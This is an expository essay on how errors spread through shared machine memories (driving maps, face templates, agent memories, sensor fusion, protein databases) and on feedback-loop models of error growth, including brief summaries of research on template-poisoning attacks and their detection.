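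A stricter threshold for updating the template than for granting access would have kept the sister's image out of it. But Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) report in *Biometric Backdoors* that current systems generally use the same threshold for both, so that the template can keep up with changes in the user's appearance.

Some systems require independent evidence before they update a stored face template. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Microsoft's Windows Hello requires a PIN or password first. Apple's Face ID can update after a successful match, and also after a failed match if someone promptly enters the correct passcode. The passcode is good evidence as long as only the user knows it. If the user's sister knows it too, the system may add her face to the template just after rejecting it.

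The figures on how easily a template can shift come from deliberate attacks. Biggio and colleagues (2012) described how an impostor could submit a series of images that gradually replace the user's face in a template with the impostor's own. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a user who can no longer get in will enrol again, which removes the false images, so they studied an attack that leaves the user's access intact.

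When the attacker knew which recognition network the system used, the attack succeeded in over 70 per cent of cases with fewer than ten attempts to add an image. Without that knowledge, it succeeded in about 15 per cent. The system's ordinary error rates hardly changed, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. It is uncertain how well these success rates predict accidental drift, because a sister does not choose images to move the template as an attacker does, but her face starts much closer to it.

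The countermeasure checks the direction of the updates. Images that pull a template towards another person's face tend to move it the same way each time, while changes in pose or lighting move it in less consistent directions. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the angle between successive updates and detected over 99 per cent of attacks after two added images, with some false alarms. When the detector was set to miss attacks as often as it flagged genuine updates, both rates were between 7 and 14 per cent, depending on what had changed in the user's appearance. The same test might catch accidental drift, since the sister's images would also move the template in one direction.

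### Robots and agents that repeat their experience

Some robots and software agents use a language model to plan their actions and keep a memory of past tasks. When given a new task, the agent retrieves the most similar past ones and uses them as examples. It can then reuse methods that worked, but it can also repeat failures it didn't notice.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (a different Xiong from the one who built the map tiles), tested three such agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output followed the old output. The researchers then varied what entered the memory and what left it:

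| Rule for the memory | Hospital records: failures | Driving: failures | Network attacks: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct starting examples, nothing added | 83.1% | 59.5% | 39.8% |
| Add everything | 87.0% | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 68.7% | 63.0% | 39.3% |
| Add what matches the true answer | 61.1% | 49.1% | 36.7% |
| Language model approves, and unhelpful records deleted | 68.0% | 66.0% | 46.9% |
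| Matches the true answer, and unhelpful records deleted | 57.4% | 48.2% | 32.3% |

(The network agent's starting examples are an exception to the first row's label, because a language model generated them.)

Adding everything made the driving agent worse than adding nothing. The amount stored does not explain the differences between the rules. The two selective rules left the agent with almost the same number of records, 1,161 and 1,178, but its failure rate was 14 points lower when the records had passed a check against the truth.

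The effect of deletion also depended on the judge. The last two rows describe a rule that removes a record once the agent has used it several times with poor average results. This rule helped all three agents when the true answers were available, but it made the driving and network agents worse when the language model was the judge, because the model sometimes misjudged the results and caused good records to be removed. Deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved was safer. It shrank the driving agent's memory by more than half, and the failure rate rose by less than one point under either judge.

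The clearest evidence that errors spread comes from a further test of the driving agent. Xiong and colleagues reran it with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones, so only the errors in memory differed. The agent did better with the correct paths from the start. The gap widened during the run when the agent had stored everything, or whatever the language model approved. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the correct paths.

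These failures are mostly bad plans or wrong code, and few are false detections in the sense used for the fleet. The network agent is the closest to a detector, and storing everything barely affected it. The strict check also used the true answers in place of a human reviewer, who would make some mistakes.

An agent can store general rules as well as records of what happened. A household robot that finds a cup in the left-hand cupboard might store the rule that cups are always there. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such a rule could return after being deleted. While the rule is in force, the robot keeps opening the left-hand cupboard, and its records fill with those attempts. If someone deletes the rule and the robot later draws lessons from the records, it may produce the same rule again.

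Wang and colleagues compared two versions of an agent that wrote itself guidance for the current task. One version discarded the guidance afterwards and the other stored it. Discarding worked better in all four combinations of language model and text-based task. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household chores, where the success rate was 54.7 per cent with discarding and 26.7 per cent with storing. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent.

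This does not prove that errors were regenerating themselves, since a stored rule can also do harm when it is retrieved for a task it does not fit. Wang and colleagues also tried to trace the cycle, but that evidence is weaker. They flagged a rule if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that did not, then checked whether later rules descended from flagged ones. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce both the bad ancestor and the bad descendant, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause.

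They also gave an agent deliberately wrong rules for 30 tasks. Its success rate was 20 per cent with the wrong rules, 23 per cent with no rules and 40 per cent with good ones. The three-point loss is about one task, so the experiment shows the value of good rules much more clearly than the harm of bad ones. Memory was useful overall. Averaged over nine settings, an agent succeeded about 41 per cent of the time with no memory of earlier tasks, 49 per cent when it stored only rules and 53.5 per cent when it stored only records.

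Using a language model to vet the rules before they enter the memory gave mixed results. On an online shopping task, vetting raised the success rate of the agent that stored rules from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. Giving the same vetted rules to the agent that normally discards its guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

In these experiments, each agent learned from its own experience. If a fleet of robots shared one memory, a robot could retrieve the record of a failure that it never had the chance to notice, and its own attempt would add another record for the others to follow.

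### Speed, reach and removal

| Store | How soon an error can take hold | How far it reaches | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving map | When the next car passes | One place, but every car that goes there | Deleting the entry, or clearing and rebuilding the tile |
| Tracker memory | Within a fraction of a second | One object in one video | Marking the object again |
| Face gallery | After one or a few false acceptances | One person's template, on every device that uses it | Enrolling the person again |
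| Agent memory | At the next similar task | Any task that resembles the first | Deleting the record and whatever the agent derived from it |

The tracker fails fastest, but its error is the easiest to contain because the memory normally serves one video. A map error spreads more slowly but reaches many more systems. It is easier to investigate because its location is fixed, so an operator can send someone to look at the bus shelter. Errors are harder to investigate in a map of learned features, because a phantom crossing has no entry of its own in the tile. Clearing the tile would delete the error, but also everything correct the cars had learned there.

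Agent memories are the least local of the four, because a record isn't tied to a fixed location and can influence any similar task. They are also the hardest to clean. Re-enrolling a user replaces every image in a face template, but deleting a bad record from an agent's memory leaves all the later records that the agent based on it.

An error in any of these stores can also pass into a training set. Suppose the fleet's map raises a car's confidence that the shadow is a pedestrian from 3 per cent to 75, and the car uploads the detection as a training example. The example is labelled "pedestrian", with no record that most of the confidence came from the map. Deleting the map entry would stop other cars from consulting it, but the label would remain, and the next detector could learn to report the shadow as a pedestrian without any map.

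## When copies pass for independent confirmation

A shared database can also make one mistake look like several independent observations. Many databases keep every report and count how many agree, because ten cars are less likely to be wrong than one. This is true only if the ten reports are independent.

Suppose ten entries, all uploaded within a few minutes, report an object on the verge by the bus shelter. The prior probability of an object there is 1 in 1,000, and each entry favours "object" by three to one. If ten cars observed the verge separately and their errors are unrelated, each entry multiplies the odds by three:

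1/999 × 3¹⁰ = 59

Ten independent entries raise the odds to 59 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If all ten derive from a single observation, the odds rise only once, to 3 to 999, a probability of 0.3 per cent. The entries may look exactly the same in both cases.

| Independent observations behind the ten entries | Probability of an object |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 7 | 69% |
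| 10 | 98% |

An entry can repeat an earlier one even if nobody copied a file. A car that reads the first entry before it looks at the verge partly repeats that entry, and so does a human reviewer who sees the machine's suggestion first. Even a car with no access to the database will repeat the error if it runs the same detector and passes the same shadow. The strength of a new report therefore depends on the earlier ones:

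strength = (chance of the report if an object is there, given the earlier reports) / (chance of the report if nothing is there, given the earlier reports)

If every car with this detector mistakes the shadow for an object, a second report is almost certain after the first, whether or not anything is there. The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and it should barely change the odds that the object exists.

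### How an observation comes back

Engineers who combine data from sensor networks call this problem double counting or data incest. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) also calls it "rumor propagation", because data a machine sends out can circulate back to it.

Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for a tracking software library, demonstrates the problem with two sensors and two computers that combine their data. Sensor 1 sends its data directly to the main computer and also to a second computer, which combines them with sensor 2's data and sends the result to the main computer. The main computer therefore receives sensor 1's data twice. When the tutorial removes the link between sensor 1 and the second computer, the main computer's estimates of the tracked objects' positions become more uncertain,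 although the sensors are the same. The duplicated data had made the original estimates overconfident.

Stone Soup plots only the uncertainty that the computer reports, but a small calculation can compare it with the actual error. The variance of an estimate is its average squared error, and one divided by the variance is called its information. When estimates are independent, their information adds up. If each sensor has a variance of 1 square metre, the second computer correctly adds 1 and 1 to get 2, for a variance of 0.5. The main computer then adds sensor 1 again, gets 3, and reports a variance of 0.33. But sensor 1 now has two-thirds of the weight, so the real variance has risen slightly, from 0.5 to (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.56.

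Overconfidence grows quickly if machines keep exchanging their conclusions. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two connected robots that take turns sending each other their estimates, each treating what it receives as independent. It calls the result circular reasoning. Suppose each robot has measured the position of the same stationary box once, with a variance of 1 square metre. Each measurement then carries an information, the inverse of variance, of 1. With each message, the receiver adds the sender's information to its own, giving totals of 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. After ten messages, one robot's estimate has the stated information of 144 measurements, which implies a typical error of 8 centimetres. The estimate is based on only two measurements, and its actual typical error is about 73 centimetres.

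Exchanging odds instead of positions has the same effect on false detections. If each robot has three-to-one evidence of an object and their errors are unrelated, their combined evidence should raise the object's probability from a prior of 0.1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. After four messages, one of them will have counted the two observations as eight and raised the probability to 87 per cent.

Overconfidence also makes an error harder to correct. A robot that treats its estimate as if it rested on 144 measurements gives a new one less than 1 per cent of the weight, when it should give it a third. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) simulate this problem at a road junction in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*. A car and a truck track a van that is about to turn left, and they exchange estimates of its position. Ignoring the overlap between the estimates works fairly well at first,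 but double counting gradually makes the car's estimate of the van's path overconfident. When the van turns, the car's estimate overshoots the bend. The result comes from a single run, although the researchers describe it as typical.

Vehicles can make correlated errors even if they never exchange messages. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that data streams can be correlated because they use the same map or prior. It recommends that, where possible, machines exchange what their latest measurements added instead of their complete estimates. In the fleet, a car that combined a map prior of 50 per cent with three-to-one evidence from its camera would upload "three to one" instead of 75 per cent. The next car could then use the camera evidence without counting the map again. The cars' errors would still be correlated if both cameras photographed the same misleading shadow.

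### Combining estimates of unknown origin

In a large network, it soon becomes impossible to keep track of which estimate contains which measurement. Covariance intersection is a method for combining two estimates when nobody knows how far they overlap. For a single quantity, such as a distance, the ordinary rule and the cautious one are:

ordinary: 1/*V* = 1/*V*₁ + 1/*V*₂

covariance intersection: 1/*V* = *ω*/*V*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*V*₂

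*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of the two estimates, *V* is the variance of the combined one, and *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make *V* as small as possible. The combined estimate uses the same weights, which add up to one, so anything both estimates contain counts only once. If both robots had included the same measurement, a share *ω* of its information would come from one robot and the remaining 1 − *ω* from the other.

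Forsling and colleagues prove that covariance intersection never reports a variance smaller than the real one, however strongly the errors are correlated, provided that neither original estimate was overconfident. In the two-sensor example, the estimate from sensor 1 has a variance of 1 and the estimate from the second computer has a variance of 0.5. Giving the second estimate all the weight minimizes *V*, so the main computer keeps that estimate. This is correct because the estimate from sensor 1 contains no new information.

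Covariance intersection understates the accuracy of the combined estimate when the original estimates are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, combining them should halve the variance, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. A second car's observation then makes no difference to the reported accuracy.

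Covariance intersection does better when each estimate is accurate in a different direction. Suppose one sensor measures distance with a variance of 1 and sideways position with a variance of 9, and another sensor does the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. This is twice the 0.9 that independent estimates would allow, but either sensor alone would leave a variance of 9 in one direction. If nothing is known about the correlation, no method can guarantee a tighter result, according to research that Forsling and colleagues review. Funk and colleagues obtain a tighter result by using partial knowledge of which data are independent.

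An estimate of a phantom pedestrian's position does not show whether anything is there. The same principle can be applied to that question by weighting the odds. Ten reports of three to one, each raised to the power of 0.1, have a combined strength of three, which gives a 0.3 per cent probability of an object. This is correct if the reports are copies. But if ten cars had independently seen a real obstacle, the method would still give 0.3 per cent when the right answer was 98, and a car that relied on it might not brake. Designers who cannot tell copies from separate observations have to risk either this error or the opposite one, counting copies as independent confirmation.

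Covariance intersection also cannot correct an overconfident first report. If the detector wrongly treats its reading of the shadow as a thousand times more likely with an object present than without one, a single report raises the probability of an object from a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 50 per cent.

### False matches between maps

When several robots explore a building, each makes its own map, measured from wherever it started. To merge two maps, software looks for a place that both robots have seen, such as a doorway, and uses it to line the maps up. A false positive here is a match between two different doorways that look alike.

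Suppose three correct matches place robot B's starting point 20.0, 20.2 and 19.9 metres east of robot A's, and a false one places it 50 metres east. Averaging all four gives 27.5 metres, so even the correctly mapped rooms are misplaced relative to each other. The usual defence is to check whether the matches are consistent. The software starts at one matched doorway, follows robot A's path to another, crosses to robot B's map there, and follows robot B's path back. If both matches are right, this circuit should end where it began, apart from small measurement errors. Any circuit that includes the false match ends about 30 metres from its start. The software can therefore keep the largest group of matches that agree and discard the rest.

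This works well against isolated errors, but a building may have two identical corridors. If robot B drives down one of them while robot A's map contains the other, ten doorways in a row may match their counterparts. All ten matches will place robot B's starting point 50 metres too far east, and the circuits between them will close perfectly. If the software keeps the largest group, it will accept these ten matches and reject a smaller group of three correct ones. The ten matches all result from the resemblance between the corridors, so counting them as one piece of evidence would have prevented the mistake.

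A bad merge can also cause more false matches. Once the merged map puts the two corridors in the same place, software that uses the map to decide where to look for matches will compare them again on every visit. Barometer readings that show the robots are on different floors would be independent evidence against the match.

### Protein databases

Biologists have documented copied errors more thoroughly than engineers have, because public protein databases go back decades and laboratory experiments can determine the correct label for many entries. These databases are a parallel to machine perception rather than an example of it, since no camera is involved and the software usually copies labels instead of training on them.

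Proteins are chains of amino acids, and laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of the known ones. For most of the others, software searches a database for a protein with a similar amino acid sequence and copies the description of its function. That description may itself be a copy of another similar protein's description.

Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) use the term "chains of misannotation" for errors that spread from one database entry to another. Their paper, *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, extends a probabilistic model of this spread to databases arranged in a hierarchy. The model was first published in 2002 and applied to a simple database.

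A simpler calculation shows why chains matter. If 5 per cent of copying steps introduce an error and later steps never correct one, about 60 per cent of entries will still be right ten steps from an experiment. Now suppose that a fraction *q* of new entries come from experiments and are correct. The others copy a random existing entry, errors included, and a fraction *e* of these copying steps turn a correct description into a wrong one. In the long run, the share of wrong entries approaches

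(1 − *q*)*e* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*e*)

If *e* is 5 per cent and 10 per cent of new entries come from experiments, 31 per cent of the database ends up wrong. If only 1 per cent come from experiments, 83 per cent ends up wrong. The copying software is equally accurate in both cases, but the second has much less independent evidence to dilute the copying errors.

#### Errors in four databases

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues measured the errors in real databases in *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009). They checked 7,255 entries labelled as members of 37 enzyme families whose functions were well established by experiment. They counted an entry as wrong if its sequence did not match the family closely enough or lacked a part that the reaction requires. The table gives the average share of wrong entries for three of the six larger groups, or superfamilies.

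| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG | Swiss-Prot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% | about 0% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% | about 0% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% | 4% |

In the worst superfamily, the average exceeded 60 per cent in the first three databases, which rely mainly on automated labels. People review Swiss-Prot's entries and check them against experimental evidence. The results suggest that this review removes most errors of this kind, but Swiss-Prot still has others. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) cites an earlier study that found errors in 33 to 43 per cent of Swiss-Prot's annotations across five types.

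The similar figures for the enolase group show how copies can mislead a careful researcher. Schnoes and colleagues note that many sequences in the databases are identical and have identical labels. A researcher who finds the same function for an enzyme in GenBank, TrEMBL and KEGG might therefore take as strong confirmation what may be three copies of one label.

In GenBank NR, 85 per cent of the wrong entries were false positives in which the label was more specific than the evidence supported. For example, the sequence might show only that an enzyme belonged to a superfamily, while the label named one family within it. A detector makes a comparable mistake if its data show only that something beside the road is tall and dark, but it stores the object as "pedestrian".

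The errors also became more common. Almost none of the entries submitted for these families in 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40 per cent of those submitted in 2005. The 37 families are probably harder to label than most, so these rates do not apply to the databases as a whole. But the researchers' checks seem reliable. Laboratories later tested 27 of the enzymes, and the results agreed with the researchers' verdict in 26 cases.

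#### Was it copying?

An error rate can rise without errors spreading from one entry to another. Schnoes and colleagues found one enzyme labelled "mandelate racemase" that almost certainly does something else, and 11 very similar entries with the same wrong name. They also found that after a protein was mislabelled, similar proteins with the same wrong label often appeared in later years. They interpret this as a sign of propagation, but the databases recorded too little about where the labels came from to confirm it. A program that mislabels one sequence will probably mislabel similar ones in the same way, even if it never uses the earlier entry.

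A shared spelling mistake is clearer evidence of copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports that 99 protein entries contained the word "Putaitve" instead of "Putative". Of these, 62 fell into eight groups of related proteins. A program could misjudge the function of several related proteins independently, but it would be unlikely to misspell the same word in all of them, so the related entries were probably copied. Some of the other 37 may come from people who made the same typing error independently.

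*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2005) traces an error from one protein to another. Its method compares a protein with all the known enzyme classes, finds the ten proteins with the most similar pattern of matches, and counts how many belong to each class. One protein, P94598, received a probability of 1 for the wrong class because all ten belonged to it. According to the paper, P94598 had ended up among them because it strongly resembled another protein, P95544, which the database had put in the wrong class. When the researchers corrected that one entry, the method classified P94598 correctly, which shows that the agreement among the ten proteins had depended on a single bad record.

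Jones and colleagues estimated error rates for labels that curators had inferred from similar sequences and for labels based on other evidence. They added errors to a database at known rates, measured how much this reduced agreement between the labels of similar proteins, and worked backwards to estimate the original error rate. The estimate was 49 per cent for inferred labels and 13 to 18 per cent for the others. These figures depend on an assumption about how well the labels would agree if none were wrong. The researchers also counted a label as a mismatch if it was merely more or less specific than the other, so an "error" is not always a false function. The gap between the two groups is still large, and it is a good reason not to infer more labels from inferred ones.

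#### Why corrections do not follow the copies

Correcting the original entry does not correct its copies. Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked a random sample of 111 of the wrong entries in GenBank NR. Only three had been corrected, and one more no longer listed a function. GenBank is partly an archive of what researchers submitted, so only the submitter can change an entry.

In *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (2022), Goudey, Geard and colleagues examined how well GenBank documents the sources of its labels. Of 123 million bacterial records, 73 per cent had structured information about the source, and about a tenth of those pointed to a source that no longer existed as a separate record. Some of these sources had been merged with duplicates, so a broken link does not mean that the label is wrong. But anyone checking the label can no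 longer follow the link to its source, and the remaining 27 per cent of records had no structured source information.

The misspelling shows how long this can take. By the time of the 2022 review, curators had corrected many of the early entries, but "Putaitve" still appeared in 83 records in GenBank and 46 in RefSeq, a related database. More consequential errors can last as long. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* describes a set of enzymes that researchers first mislabelled in the 1990s. Databases and scientific papers repeated the mistake for more than 20 years.

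Goudey and colleagues also found that labelling software often calculates a confidence score for a label, but databases rarely store it. A label that barely qualified then looks the same as one from a laboratory experiment. It is then copied as if it were certain, much as a detector is trained on a shadow that scored 0.72.

All these studies reconstruct what happened from old records. The antivirus company Kaspersky has described a more direct test, in which it deliberately labelled some harmless files as malicious on a scanning service shared with other companies. Those companies' products later flagged the same files. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because nothing in a harmless file should lead several companies to flag it independently.

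### Are different models separate witnesses?

A fleet operator who distrusts repeated reports from one detector might ask for a second opinion from a different model. How useful that opinion is depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two models reports an object in 90 per cent of the frames that contain one and in 1 per cent of those that do not. A report from one model is then 90 times as likely when an object is present as when it is absent. If the models' errors are independent, both report an object in 81 per cent of the frames that contain one and in 0.01 per cent of the empty ones, so a joint report is 8,100 times as likely when an object is present. Now suppose that half of one model's false detections are repeated by the other, and that both report an object in 85 per cent of the frames that contain one. They then agree on a false object in 0.5 per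 cent of empty frames, and a joint report is only 170 times as likely when an object is present. The second model's report slightly less than doubles the odds that the object is real, whereas an independent report would multiply them by 90.

Two models from different companies may make the same mistake for several reasons. They may have trained on the same public images, with the same labeling errors, or one may have learned from labels the other produced. The picture itself may also be misleading enough to cause the same error in both. Forsling and colleagues describe a similar problem with sensors. If two sensors interfere with each other, their errors are correlated, and so are any estimates made from them on separate computers. Storing the estimates separately does not remove the correlation.

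Humans can also make the same errors as a machine without copying it. In the simulated consultations, some doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it. Asking doctors to review the case without showing them the AI's answer would prevent copying, but it would not have made those doctors' diagnoses independent confirmation of the AI's.

The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of whether their errors are independent. Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree in at least 90 per cent of cases even if their errors are unrelated. A better test is to take the cases that the first model got wrong, according to independent evidence, and count how often the second gives the same wrong answer. The next step is to compare that rate with the second model's error rate on similar cases that the first got right.

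Correlation also limits what a larger fleet can contribute. If *n* equally accurate estimates have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, ten cars are worth about five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten cars are worth 1.8, and a thousand are still worth slightly less than two. At that point, one lidar reading of the verge would tell the operator more than another thousand photographs of the shadow.

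## When errors grow, level off or die out

False entries reach a shared database in two ways. Detectors would make some of the mistakes whatever the database contained, and they make others only because an earlier error is already stored there. The simplest model adds the two together:

next error share = *b* + *g* × present error share

The new error *b* is the share of entries that would be wrong each round if the database had been clean. The loop gain *g* is the number of new stored errors that each existing error causes in a round. The equation is only an illustration, and it assumes that the fleet replaces every entry each round and that *b* and *g* never change.

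If *b* is 1 per cent and the database starts clean, the error share develops as follows:

| Loop gain | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | Grows until something saturates |
| 1.2 | 7.4% | 26% | 100% (by round 17) | Grows until something saturates |

With a gain below one, the share settles at *b*/(1 − *g*), the value at which the next share equals the present one. When the gain is close to one, small changes in it have a large effect on the final share. Raising the gain from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the final share from 5 to 10 per cent, and raising it to 0.95 increases the share to 20 per cent.

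Errors die out only if *b* falls to zero as well. Suppose engineers fix the detector when 5 per cent of entries are wrong, so that only stored errors cause new ones. The share of wrong entries then falls below half a per cent in four rounds if the gain is 0.5, and in eleven if it is 0.8. If the gain is 1.2, the share keeps rising despite the fix.

No real database would reach 100 per cent as the last row does, because each error has less effect as fewer correct entries remain to go wrong. If that effect shrinks in proportion to the share of correct entries, a database with a gain of 1.2 levels off with about 21 per cent of its entries wrong.

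### What determines the gain

In a map that cars read while driving, the gain is a product of several factors. Suppose that 40 cars read each false pedestrian entry before it expires, and that a fifth of them, or 8, pass the place on a sunny afternoon. A quarter of those, or 2, falsely report a pedestrian only because of the entry. If reviewers reject 70 per cent of these reports before the database stores them, the gain is 0.6. If the fleet outgrows its review team and reviewers reject only 40 per cent, the gain is 1.2, although the detector and the map work as before.

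The calculation leaves out cars that would have reported the shadow without the map, which belong to *b*. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian every time, with or without the map, the map can hold hundreds of entries for that shadow even though its loop gain is zero.

The same equation gives the factor in Taori and Hashimoto's limit on drift. If people label *m* new images per round and the model labels *k*, the model's errors affect only *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the new labels, and this fraction is the gain, *g*. Then 1 − *g* is *m*/(*m* + *k*), and the long-run error is *b* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

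Keeping old entries slows the approach to this level but does not change the level itself. Without human labels, the gain is exactly one, so the drift has no limit. The gain cannot exceed one under Taori and Hashimoto's assumptions, but the gain of a map entry can easily exceed one because many cars read the same entry.

### Two checkers that make opposite mistakes

A single gain applies equally to all errors, but false positives and misses can turn into each other when a system corrects itself. The system creates a false positive if it relabels an empty patch of verge as "pedestrian", and a miss if it relabels a real pedestrian as "background".

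*P-N Learning* (Kalal, Matas and Mikolajczyk, 2010) modelled this exchange for a detector that learns from video. A person marks the object in the first frame, and a tracker follows it. A positive checker relabels anything the detector missed near the tracker's path as "object". A negative checker relabels any detection far from the path as "background", since a single object cannot be in two places. The system adds the corrected examples to the training set and updates the detector. Because trackers can drift onto the wrong object, the system uses a stretch of the path only if the end of that stretch still closely resembles the example the person marked.

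Each checker has a recall, the share of the relevant errors that it corrects, and a precision, the share of its corrections that are right. The positive checker's are *R*₊ and *P*₊, and the negative checker's are *R*₋ and *P*₋. A checker with a precision of 0.8 makes one wrong correction for every four right ones, or (1 − *P*)/*P* = 0.25 wrong corrections per right one. The transition matrix shows how many errors each present error leads to in the next round:

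| | Per false positive now | Per miss now |
|---|---|---|
| False positives next round | 1 − *R*₋ | *R*₊ × (1 − *P*₊)/*P*₊ |
| Misses next round | *R*₋ × (1 − *P*₋)/*P*₋ | 1 − *R*₊ |

This matrix replaces the single gain. Its two eigenvalues are the factors by which certain fixed mixtures of the two errors grow or shrink each round. Both kinds of error eventually die out if both eigenvalues have absolute values below one.

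Suppose both checkers have a recall of 0.5, and the positive checker has a precision of 0.8 and the negative one 0.9. The top row of the matrix is then 0.5 and 0.125, and the bottom row is 0.056 and 0.5. The eigenvalues are 0.5 ± √(0.125 × 0.056), or about 0.58 and 0.42. If both precisions are 0.2 instead, the off-diagonal entries are both 2, and the eigenvalues are 2.5 and −1.5. The next table starts from 100 errors of each kind and adds a case with one poor checker and one good one.

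| Precision of positive checker | Precision of negative checker | Largest eigenvalue | False positives and misses after 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 63 and 56 | 8 and 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 250 and 56 | 141 and 23 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 250 and 250 | About 9,800 of each |

The positive checker in the middle row is wrong four times out of five, yet the errors die out. For each miss it corrects, it creates four false positives. When the negative checker corrects those four, it creates 0.11 misses for each one, or 0.44 in all. Each miss therefore leads to less than half a new miss, so the errors shrink with each exchange.

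As long as both checkers correct at least some errors, the condition on the eigenvalues is met when the two precisions add up to more than one. Recall affects only how fast the errors grow or shrink. Kalal and his co-authors point out that even a checker with a precision close to zero may be usable, but under this rule its partner would need a precision close to one.

The middle row also shows that an early rise does not prove that errors will keep growing. False positives jump from 100 to 250 in the first round and do not fall below 100 until the seventh.

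A database that records detections but cannot record absences has no negative checker, so in the model *R*₋ is zero and nothing removes a false positive. If its positive checker has a precision of 0.8, correcting 100 misses permanently adds 25 false positives. In a simulation with checkers that never made a mistake, Kalal and colleagues found that using only the positive checker reduced the detector's precision, and using only the negative one reduced its recall.

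A test of the theory used a video of a car and simulated checkers with all four rates set to the same value. In this case, the matrix predicts that the detector will improve as long as the checkers' error rate is below 50 per cent. The detector did improve up to that point, and above it performance dropped suddenly.

With real checkers on ten videos, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.22 to 0.99, and the detector's F1 score rose in every video. In the hardest video, which showed a panda that kept changing its pose, only 31 per cent of the positive checker's corrections were right, against 96 per cent of the negative checker's. The detector found 16 per cent of the panda's appearances, up from 1 per cent, but its precision, the share of its detections that were right, fell from 79 to 51 per cent. Eigenvalues below one therefore do not guarantee that precision will be higher by the end of a video.

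In his thesis, *Tracking Learning Detection*, Kalal (2011) explains that he wanted such a theory because it is fairly easy to design many weak checkers that each correct one specific kind of error, but their combined effect had been unclear. The matrix gives that combined effect for a fixed set of examples. If new data also brought 10 false positives and 10 misses each round, the checkers in the table's first row would hold the totals at about 26 false positives and 23 misses.

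### Errors that vanish only on paper

The models so far count errors against the truth, but an operator usually sees only how far a model's predictions differ from the stored labels. Veprikov and colleagues studied this difference for models that predict a number, using the residual, which is the stored value minus the predicted one. Their theorem assumes that, at each step of repeated learning, the distribution of residuals fits under a rescaled copy of one fixed curve. They prove that the residuals collapse to zero if the copies become ever narrower and spread without limit if the copies become ever wider.

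In one of their simulations, a linear model learned from a sliding window of 600 synthetic records. For a proportion of new records, which they call usage, the simulation replaced the true value with the model's prediction plus some noise. The noise represents how loosely people follow the prediction. The residuals behaved in three ways:

| Usage | Noise relative to the model's error | Residuals |
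|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Shrank towards zero |
| 10% | 0.9 | Stayed about the same |
| 100% | 3 | Kept spreading |

The gain equation gives roughly the same results. If the noise setting multiplies the variance of the model's current error, the loop gain for that variance is usage times noise, or 0, 0.09 and 3 in the three cases. The variance in the middle case should settle at about 99 per cent of its original value.

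In the first case, every new stored value is the model's own prediction. The residual would be zero even if the predictions were badly wrong, because the model is compared with itself. Similarly, if a fleet's detector labels the shadow at the bus shelter "pedestrian" every time, and the operator tests the detector against those labels, the measured error at the shelter will be zero.

The theorem is general, but the simulations used only two synthetic datasets and three versions of linear regression. The researchers also note that real users do not follow predictions at a constant rate.

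The theory grew out of Khritankov's earlier paper, *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (2021), which used the example of a model that estimates house prices. Buyers and sellers rely on the estimates, and the resulting sales become training data. Khritankov conjectured that a positive feedback loop exists if each round of learning has a contracting effect on the model's predictions. Veprikov and colleagues prove this for the case where the residuals collapse to zero.

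In *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems*, Khritankov (2023) derived sufficient conditions for a loop from how often people use the predictions and how closely they follow them. A loop must occur when these conditions hold, but may also occur when they do not.

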